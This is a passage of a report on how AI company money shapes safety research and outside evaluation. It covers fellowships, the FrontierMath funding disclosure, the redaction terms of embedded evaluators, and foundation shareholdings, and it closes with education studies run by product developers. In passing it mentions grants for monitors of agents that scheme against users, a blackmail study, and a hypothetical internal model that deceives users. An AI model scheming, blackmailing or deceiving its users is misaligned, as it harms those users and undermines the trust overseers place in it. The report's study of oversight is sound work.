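- LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with the checker trained to have as little agency as possible.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems in line, and what such systems should remember or forget.
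- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome is easier to predict.

The Alignment Project says it chose to focus on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, although it also points applicants to lists of ideas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. OpenAI gives a similar reason for contributing to the fund, arguing that companies are best placed to do research that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories that don't fit any one company's plans.

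OpenAI deserves credit for funding work so unlike its own. But if outsiders mostly did theory, the companies' own staff would do most of the research on their models. Theory is also unlikely to embarrass a sponsor, since a game theory proof doesn't show how a particular chatbot treats its users.

The AI Safety Fund takes nearly the opposite approach and pays only for research on frontier models that companies have released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects from December 2025, chosen from over 100 proposals and worth more than $5 million in total. They include software to detect biological threats, tests of AI agents' cybersecurity risks and monitors for agents that scheme against their users. An earlier grant funded a test of whether models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Companies can use such tests to assess new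 models, so the fund's sponsors benefit directly from the research.

Of the company programs, the OpenAI fellowship has the broadest list of topics, including ethics and privacy as well as the usual technical subjects. OpenAI also invites social scientists to apply. The fellows' work isn't due until February 2027, so it is too early to see whether their projects are equally broad.

Strauss and colleagues found that companies rarely study finance, hiring, advertising and copyright, among other areas, and none of these four is on any list in the table. Some neglected risks are covered, since the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call includes phishing and the Alignment Project accepts proposals on models that flatter their users. But a listed topic may not lead to a grant. The call on AI agents included research on authenticating synthetic media, and that topic doesn't appear in any of the 11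 project titles.

The companies fund some of the missing topics through other grants. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave grants for research on AI's economic and social effects to organisations including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute. Separate grants support research on mental health and teenagers. A company with a narrow safety call can therefore still fund topics outside it, but new researchers may learn from the call that "safety" means the topics it lists.

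### What researchers and the public gain

The sums are large for a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about three times Open Philanthropy's spending, and OpenAI's gift alone is more than half of it. Even so, the fund rejected more than nine in ten applicants. Many presumably had weak proposals, but 41 of those rejected had made the shortlist. If good projects would otherwise go unfunded, company money is more likely to add research than to displace it.

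The fellowships also bring new people into the field. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, and its fellows have included physicists and mathematicians. If a physicist takes up interpretability because of the fellowship, that is redirection, which is the programme's purpose and probably does little harm if the physicist would otherwise have worked outside AI safety. Redirection is more concerning when the fellow would otherwise have studied a different safety problem, such as discrimination in hiring software.

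Fellowships can also provide computing power that many students and independent researchers could not afford. An Anthropic fellow can spend about $15,000 a month on it, or around $60,000 over four months. The mentors also have inside knowledge of how frontier models work.

Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, and that share may rise as recent fellows finish their papers. Readers can't tell from this figure why the others haven't published. Their projects may have failed, as research projects often do, or the company may have preferred to keep their results private. One group of fellows released a free tool that partly traces the internal steps by which a model reaches an answer, and researchers outside the company can use it on the models it supports.

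### How a sponsor could still narrow the field

A company can influence research through a fellowship without censoring anyone. In Holman and Bruner's model, newcomers copy the methods of the most productive researchers. A fellowship makes that copying more direct, because the company's own researchers train the newcomers. Anthropic has trained more than 200 people this way in about two years. Even those who leave for universities or non-profits will take with them the company's sense of which problems matter and what counts as good evidence.

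Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time, which would be about 70 people if the rate held for all 200. Anthropic presents this as a success, and it says that it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs at other organisations. The chance of a job is attractive to fellows, but it also gives them a reason to choose projects that the company will value and to avoid annoying their mentors. The blackmail study shows that fellows can still publish inconvenient results. Each hire also leaves one fewer independent researcher who could check the company's work.

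Researchers can also come to depend on the companies' models. OpenAI's fellows get credits for its models but cannot examine its internal systems, so they can study only what the company makes available. When the credits run out, they may need more for the next project. Scientists who rely on Meta for data face the same problem. The risk is smaller for work that covers several companies' models, or for theory that needs no models.

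The length of a grant or fellowship affects which methods researchers can use. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users. Researchers in every discipline valued such research more than they practised it. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3.

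The interviews, published in August 2026, help explain those ratings. One researcher lost a major grant and had to abandon a study of how people work with AI because it would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at less than $1,000. A researcher also described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to building benchmarks, which take a few months and give a good result.

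Four or five months is enough time to test a model but hardly enough to get ethical approval, recruit participants and follow them for long. A researcher who wants to study how a year of using a chatbot affects people would need other funding or a different question. This would favour quick methods over slow ones, as in the research on heart drugs, though the companies may not intend it, because short fellowships are a sensible way to train people. The Alignment Project is less restrictive, since most of its projects are expected to last between 6 and 24 months.

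Bo and colleagues also argue that calls for technical research, such as the Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project, discourage researchers from proposing studies with people. This is their own argument, and their interviews weren't about these schemes. It fits the Superalignment grants well, since OpenAI asked for technical research. It fits the Alignment Project less well, since that scheme welcomes non-technical proposals and has a section on the biases of people who supervise AI. Judging by their titles, two of the AI Safety Fund's 11 projects also appear to compare people working with and without AI.

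The interviews also suggest that company money is only one cause of the preference for technical work. Several junior researchers said their university supervisors or institutions discouraged studies with people. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. In the survey, technical researchers valued studies with people less than researchers in sociotechnical fields did.

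The sample is itself skewed. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and those who volunteered for an interview probably already liked research with human participants. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funders become more open to research on AI's social effects.

### Records that could show an agenda effect

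The schemes' organisers have published counts of fellows, papers and grants, but these can't show what the recipients would have studied without the money. Answering that would take records that the organisers mostly hold themselves:

- every application, including rejected ones, with the topic that the applicant wanted to study
- the reviewers' scores and the cut-off for an award
- the papers and jobs of all applicants for several years before and after they applied
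- for the Alignment Project, any separate scores from company funders and a list of the projects that OpenAI's money made possible

With the scores, researchers could compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, which is called a near-miss comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of applicants in each group had worked on interpretability before they applied. Two years later, 50% of those who won a fellowship work on it, compared with 35% of those who missed out. The fellowship would then account for about 15 points of the winners' 20-point rise, and the other 5 would have happened anyway.

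To detect whether a company selects for certain topics, researchers would compare the winners' original topics with those of all applicants. If 30% of applicants but 60% of winners already worked on interpretability, the company would be favouring that topic even if nobody changed topic after winning. Anthropic would need to record each applicant's preferred topic before mentors pitch their projects, because afterwards it is hard to tell whether the company selected for a topic or applicants switched to it.

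The Anthropic programme is probably large enough for such a study, but the AI Safety Fund's 11 latest grants are too few to detect any but a very large effect. The Alignment Project's 41 shortlisted proposals that won no grant are a natural comparison group for its 60 winners, but comparing the two would measure the effect of the whole fund, and most of its money comes from sources other than OpenAI. A second round could have shown whether applicants adapt their proposals once they know that OpenAI is a backer. The UK AI Security Institute planned to open one in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year.

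## Evaluators, benchmark makers and foundations tied to AI companies

Some outside groups test AI companies' models and publish the results. An evaluator studies the company's product, so it can't choose a topic that won't embarrass the company, as a researcher on a company fellowship often can. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to write a mathematics test and owns the questions. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments but needs the company's permission to work inside it. Many safety groups also get grants from a foundation that reportedly holds Anthropic shares. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly well documented, but the foundation's holdings are not. None of the evidence so far shows that such a tie changed a published result, though the terms show where a company could have changed one.

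### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch AI kept the problems private so that AI companies couldn't train on them, as Ars Technica reported that month. A model that has seen an answer in training can repeat it without doing the mathematics.

When Epoch AI launched its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, explains that its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could name the company publicly. Epoch AI asked before the launch, but OpenAI gave permission only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for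 earlier models. Epoch AI then added OpenAI to its paper and announced the partnership, so the public learned of the funding only when OpenAI's model set a record, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* points out. Epoch AI still didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians didn't know either. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI didn't do so systematically. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that Epoch AI hadn't written to contractors even after the December announcement. The contractor believed that some of the paper's named authors hadn't known about the funding, and that most contractors expected only Epoch AI to run the test.

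Epoch AI's January explanation set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them.
- OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a "holdout" of 50 problems for which it gets no solutions.
- Epoch AI can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI can't share the problems or solutions with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

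OpenAI therefore had no control over which scores Epoch AI published. But unlike its competitors, it could study the test in advance. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout in January, so the holdout couldn't have been used to check the December record.

Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the answers, and no evidence has emerged that it trained o3 on them. But a company can also gain from a test without training on it. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which means comparing versions of a model and keeping the one that does best. Suppose ten versions can each solve 25% of such problems on average. On 250 problems, chance moves a score up or down by about 2.7 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the ten scores vary independently, the best will be about 4 points too high on average, so the company would report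 about 29% for a model that solves 25% on average. That difference is far too small to explain a jump from 2% to 25%, but it could determine which of two companies with close scores ranks higher.

The holdout is probably too small to detect an advantage of that size. If a model's true score were 25% on both sets, the gap between its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 would fall within about 13 points 95% of the time by chance alone. The holdout would reveal a model that had memorised hundreds of solutions, but detecting careful tuning would require a larger holdout. OpenAI also has the wording of the 50 problems and could, in principle, pay mathematicians to solve them.

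Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open. It promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public without waiting to be asked. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. It kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned another set of even harder problems.

The original deal can fairly be defended on the grounds that the benchmark might have been much smaller, or might not have existed, without a company's money. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI, and the technology investor Nat Friedman had paid only for a pilot. But the need for money doesn't explain why the contract gave OpenAI control over the disclosure of its name. Readers of the November announcement didn't know about the tie, so they couldn't take it into account.

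### What embedded evaluators can publish

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company, with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, whereas benchmarks test a model from outside. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to host such evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would host them. Both companies also made commitments on outside evaluation under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

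Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

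A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks |
| Veto | None | None over unfavourable findings | None over findings on released models, but no results on internal-only models |
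| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to explain the limits | METR can disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can disclose which access OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

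OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. Review at Anthropic seems to have been quick so far. METR published its first report there on 5 November, one week after finishing the work.

The most important difference concerns models that a company uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will study at least one such model but can't publish results about it. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep details of an unreleased model private, but the rule prevents publication on the whole subject, whatever the findings are. If Transluce found that a released model behaved well and an internal one deceived its users, the public would learn only about the released model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees the company, but it isn't an outside regulator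 and has no evident duty to publish them.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction, on what its team learns in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it also means that a worried employee can't count on the report including what they tell an evaluator. The evaluator can still learn from the conversation what to look for. In Meta's election project, outside academics sometimes didn't know which data to ask for, and working alongside employees should make that less of a problem. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal.

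OpenAI also influences who does the work and what they examine. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI specified that METR's main assessment would cover the company's largest reinforcement learning training run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that scope. Disputes with Transluce go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board committee.

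Goodfire's researchers will examine what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. This role is less like an auditor's, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which he takes as a sign of Goodfire's motives. The refusal does suggest that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

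Critics complained that the pilot fell short of the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the original pledge. Some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

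### A report with most of the key evidence removed

A company's right to redact can matter a lot even when it has no veto, as METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

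Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, because a company's rate of progress and the reasons for it are among its most valuable secrets. A report on whether a model gives dangerous medical advice would probably need fewer redactions. The assessment also began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the "narrow" redactions in the table.

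Readers of a redacted report can see METR's conclusion and know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusion. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which makes its independence from Anthropic more important than it would be in a study with public data.

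### METR's money and its need for access

METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it does use free access and computing credits from them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment but used free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), mostly for data analysis. Transluce has similar terms with OpenAI, which pays for computing, equipment and workspace but not for staff.

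METR doesn't seem to need company fees. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator with that much funding depends less on any one company's goodwill than a small firm that relies on audit fees. The free tokens are also a weaker tie than a salary, since METR's staff don't personally gain from them.

Access is harder to replace, because only Anthropic can let METR see Anthropic's internal records, and it can stop doing so. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, so the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading. A bank can't remove its supervisors for writing a report it dislikes. Transluce has a similar problem, because it will write its first report while negotiating access for its second.

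Public commitments offer some protection. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, METR could say so, and the company would look as if it had something to hide. The commitments work less well if a company instead responds more slowly to requests or offers a narrower assessment next time, because outsiders would find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution. Transluce plans to publish each request that OpenAI refuses, which would make such changes easier to detect.

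Gyges also thinks that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially. The concern about size was partly justified at the time. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, to assess a company that produces some of the world's most capable models. The current team of six is larger but still small.

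Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but argues that the law would disqualify an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit. The standard is reasonable, but applying it to AI safety would rule out many qualified evaluators, because the field is small and the people who know how to test AI models often trained or worked with the people who build them. Social media research had much the same problem, as few experienced reviewers had no company ties.

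Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part. The operational part is harder for any embedded evaluator to meet, since an embedded evaluator needs the company's building, equipment and permission to work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has published minimum conditions that cover access, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. Transluce will use these conditions to document the terms of its pilot. If others do the same, readers can at least compare evaluators' terms.

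### Foundations with money in Anthropic

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on a company's success if a foundation that funds it owns shares in that company. Coefficient Giving, the AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Good Ventures reportedly holds Anthropic shares. If so, the money available for safety grants depends partly on Anthropic's value.

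The size of the holding is uncertain. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed in a social media post that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that the shares make up most of its portfolio. A social media post isn't good evidence for such a specific figure. US private foundations must list their investments in a public tax return, so the 2025 return should show what Good Ventures itself held at the end of that year, though it might show less if the shares are in a separate company or charity.

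Anthropic's own filing is less likely to help. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company has filed an S-1, the document US companies submit before selling shares to the public. An S-1 has to name investors who own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A $7.7 billion stake would reach 5% only if the company were worth $154 billion or less, but investors already valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026.

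The grants are easier to trace than the shares. Epoch AI's *support us* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totaling about $47.8 million. Nearly half of that came from a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Another grant, of $70,000 in March 2025, was for improvements to FrontierMath. Epoch AI therefore has ties to two competitors. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI's best-known benchmark, and Epoch AI's largest listed grants come from a funder with reported wealth in Anthropic. Biases towards the two companies might partly offset each other, but that can't be relied on.

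Other evaluators have links to Open Philanthropy. In 2022 it gave about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began before becoming a separate organisation. It also helped fund the launch of Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. If a funder's stake in Anthropic influenced Apollo at all, it would give Apollo a reason to judge OpenAI too harshly.

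### Whether the shares could influence an evaluator

Bass argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, because the organisations that fund METR would lose their wealth if the company failed. This argument needs separate evidence that the funders hold a large stake in Anthropic, that METR relies on them, and that METR's staff consider the share price when they write reports. A 2022 grant to METR's former parent organisation provides little evidence that METR relies on these funders, and the identity of the donors behind the $71 million matters much more to that question.

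An invented example shows how strong the incentive might be. Suppose a foundation holds $7.7 billion in one company's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, roughly the minimum that US law requires of private foundations. An evaluator receives 2% of the resulting $385 million in grants, or $7.7 million a year. If a critical report cuts the company's value by 1%, the foundation will give away $3.85 million less each year, and the evaluator will lose $77,000 of that. Few organisations would ruin their reputation to avoid such a small loss. If a report led a government to block a major product and halved the company's value, the evaluator would lose half its grant, about $3.85 million a year. The incentive is therefore weak for ordinary criticism and much stronger for the rare finding that threatens the whole company, which is when independence matters most.

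Selection could have a larger effect than fear of losing money. The staff of a safety foundation may sincerely agree with Anthropic about which risks matter and how to test for them, and they may fund evaluators who think the same way. The personal connections are also close. Holden Karnofsky, who used to co-lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. The foundation would have made similar funding choices to some extent even if it had never owned shares, so confirming that it held them wouldn't show that they caused those choices.

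Bass also claims that groups with this funding exaggerate the dangers of AI because fear creates hype for the models and demand for regulation that suits Anthropic. The two claims together are hard to test, because any finding fits one of them. If METR reports that a model is safe, it can be accused of protecting the company, and if it reports that a model is dangerous, it can be accused of advertising the company's power. The argument would be more useful with a prediction of which findings the money should produce. For example, evaluators with this funding might give Anthropic better marks than OpenAI for the same behaviour, while evaluators with other funding treat the two alike.

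Shares in a foundation must serve charitable purposes, so Moskovitz and Tuna can't keep the gains for themselves. If the share price rises, they have more to donate, including to Anthropic's critics. But a funder might still hesitate to damage the source of its grant money. The foundation could reduce that concern by selling the shares, which will be easier once they trade publicly, or by letting a separate body choose which evaluators to fund.

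The founders' giving may eventually matter more. All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which consists largely of Anthropic shares. The pledges are not yet grants, and most of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI, such as global health. But if even a small part goes to AI safety, the founders of a company under evaluation could become some of the field's largest donors. They could give through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants without being named in the public record of each one. An evaluator might then truthfully report that it takes no money from AI companies, and readers would have no simple way to learn that an AI company's founder had paid for its work.

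### A simulation of the evaluation market

It is hard to observe what an evaluator would have reported under different funding, so some researchers simulate it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each company has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the companies decide what to improve, the evaluator publishes scores, and everyone else reacts.

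A benchmark score is a weighted sum of a company's abilities plus some random error. Companies can't see the weights but gradually learn them from their results. Published scores never fall because companies report their best attempt, which tends to be one where the random error raised the score. Customers use the scores to choose a product, but their satisfaction depends on the company's true abilities, weighted by what each customer needs. The main outcome is the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match it.

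Suppose a company has 80 points for reasoning and 50 for communication, the only two abilities in this invented example. The benchmark weights reasoning at 90% and communication at 10%, while customers weight them at 40% and 60%. The company's benchmark score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77, but customer satisfaction is only 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62. If the company adds 10 points of reasoning, its score rises by 9 and satisfaction by 4, so the gap widens from 15 to 20 even though the improvement is real and nobody has cheated.

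Keeping a benchmark private, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, can stop a company from studying the test, but it doesn't make the test measure what customers need. In the main experiment, private benchmarks narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few, depending on which abilities the hidden questions rewarded.

Dave and colleagues also considered evaluators who depend on revenue from the companies they test. They didn't isolate the effect of that dependence, so its size in the simulation isn't yet known. Researchers could measure it by running the simulated market twice with the same random events, changing only the source of the evaluator's income, and comparing the gaps.

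Such a comparison would still rest on an assumption about how evaluators respond to money. An evaluator that feared losing a client could delay a bad score, drop an awkward benchmark or give more weight to the client's strengths, and each choice would affect the market differently. Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and they acknowledge that its structure partly determines the gap it measures. In some runs a language model makes the strategic decisions for the companies, funders and regulator, but the researchers did too few of these runs to draw firm statistical conclusions. A realistic simulation would need records of what evaluators did when a company threatened to stop paying them or giving them access.

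## Education products tested by their developers

Many companies that sell reading and maths programmes to schools test those programmes themselves or pay someone else to. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared such studies with independent ones. For the same programme, the average benefit was about 1.7 times as large in the developers' studies. This is the clearest measurement in education of how industry funding affects results.

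An **effect size** is the difference between the average scores of students who used a programme and students who didn't, divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread). A 5-point difference on a test with a standard deviation of 25 points is an effect size of 0.20. The **developer effect** is the average effect size in studies that a product's developer ran or paid for, minus the average in independent studies.

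The gap matters because US law encourages schools to buy products with scientific backing. According to the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, low-achieving schools with disadvantaged students must choose rigorously tested programmes to get federal school improvement money. If developers' studies overstate the benefits, a school may choose a worse programme over a better one.

### What the clearinghouse accepts

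Wolf and colleagues took their studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive that the US Department of Education launched in 2002. According to one of its older handbooks, the clearinghouse judges the quality of existing research, rather than testing programmes itself, and reports the findings of studies that meet its standards.

To qualify, a study has to compare students who got a programme with similar students who didn't. Randomised trials and studies that assigned the programme by a cut-off score can earn the top rating. Studies that match the groups in other ways can qualify if the groups started out alike.

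The standards let a developer run the study or write the test. But they exclude a lot of weak research, so poor study design is unlikely to explain the gap, just as in the Cochrane review of drug trials.

### How the comparison worked

A 2019 working paper by Wolf and three colleagues covered about 170 reading and maths studies, some from as far back as 1984, and classed 96 as independent and 73 as developer studies. A study counted as a developer study if the product's inventor, its distributor or an employee of either took part in the research, or if the developer paid an outside researcher to do it. Research by a university team under contract to the developer was therefore classed as a developer study even if the company never interfered.

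Reports didn't always disclose who had funded the study, and Wolf often had to ask the researchers. If she missed any company funding, she would have counted a developer's study as independent, which would probably make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

Simply comparing the average effects from developer and independent studies could mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one-to-one tutoring has an effect of 0.40 and whole-class programmes an effect of 0.10, regardless of who runs the study. If eight of ten developer studies test tutoring but only two of ten independent studies do, the averages will be 0.34 and 0.16. The developers' average is more than twice as high, even though no study overstates the effect it measures.

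A meta-regression deals with this by estimating several differences at once. In simplified form:

effect size = *a* + *b* × developer + *c* × tutoring + differences between studies + chance

"Developer" is 1 for a developer study and 0 for an independent one, and "tutoring" is coded the same way. *b* is the gap between developer and independent studies of the same type of programme. In the invented example, *a* is 0.10, *c* is 0.30 and *b* is correctly zero. A real analysis has more terms and gives more weight to studies with more precise results.

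Wolf and her colleagues took into account the type of programme, the students' ages and the number of students, because tutoring, younger children and small studies all tend to go with larger effects. The working paper reported benefits 70% greater in developer studies, and developers' results were still higher within many subcategories. The published version reports that, for the same programme, effects in developer studies were 1.7 times as large as in other studies, after controlling for study and programme features.

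If developers get larger effects partly by writing their own tests, a regression that controls for the type of test will also leave that part of their influence out of the gap it estimates.

The comparison includes only studies of whether a programme works, so it can't show whether company money leads researchers to study products instead of, say, class sizes. The studies also predate generative AI, and the gap in results could be larger or smaller for AI tutors.

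### What the gap means for a typical student

Effect sizes are easier to picture as percentiles. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.20 moves the average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th, measured against students who did not use the programme. If independent studies of a programme find an effect of 0.20, developer studies would find about 1.7 × 0.20 = 0.34, which corresponds to the 63rd percentile. A school that relied on the developer's studies would expect its average student to overtake 13 of every 100 students instead of 8.

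The same ratio means very different things for weak and strong programmes:

| Effect in independent studies | Effect in developer studies | Average student moves from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 52nd (independent) or 54th (developer) |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 58th or 63rd |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 69th or 80th |

The first row is probably the most realistic for large trials. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations in 141 trials commissioned by public-interest bodies in Britain and the United States. Some widely sold products do no better. The National Education Policy Center discusses a study in which students who used i-Ready, a digital learning product, scored about 0.04 standard deviations higher after two years, enough to move the average student from the 50th to about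 the 51.5th percentile.

Percentiles calculated from effect sizes share a weakness with them, because both depend on how varied the students are. A gain of 5 points is an effect of 0.20 where the standard deviation is 25, but 0.33 in a more uniform group where it is 15. A developer that tested its programme on students who were similar to one another could therefore report an effect almost 1.7 times as large for the same gain in points. In *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing effect sizes across such different groups, and want evaluations to report raw effects.

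### Whether developers simply have better products

The most innocent explanation is that developers test better products. *A Framework for Learning From Null Results* notes that developers and researchers are more likely to pay for a rigorous study when they already have some evidence that a programme works.

If better products explained why developers' studies show larger gains than independent ones, the gap should shrink or vanish when both sides test the same product. Wolf and her colleagues could test this because both developers and independent researchers had studied 18 of the programmes. In the working paper, the developers' studies of these 18 tended to show gains 80% higher than the independent ones, slightly more than the overall gap of 70%. In the abstract of the published paper, which appears in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, they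 conclude that the programmes developers evaluated "were not simply more effective".

This is strong evidence against the innocent explanation, but it covers only 18 programmes, and two studies of the same programme can differ for reasons other than bias. The developer may have tested a newer version, or chosen schools where the programme fits well. An independent team may have tested it later, when thousands of schools were using it and the company could give each one less attention.

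### Unfavourable trials that stay unpublished

Wolf suspects that a company with a disappointing result will "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". Independent researchers usually have a government or foundation funder that expects a report whatever the outcome. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely to leave bad results unpublished, but they consider the cause of the gap between developers' results and independent ones unsettled.

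Selective publication could produce a gap this large even if no single study were flawed. If a programme has a true effect of 0.20 and a company tests it in many trials of 100 students each, chance will make the results vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.20. If the company publishes only the better half of its trials, their average will be about 0.36, or 80% above the true effect. With 1,000 students per trial, chance matters less, and the published average would be about 0.25. Unpublished trials are therefore a much better explanation for inflated results in small studies than in large ones.

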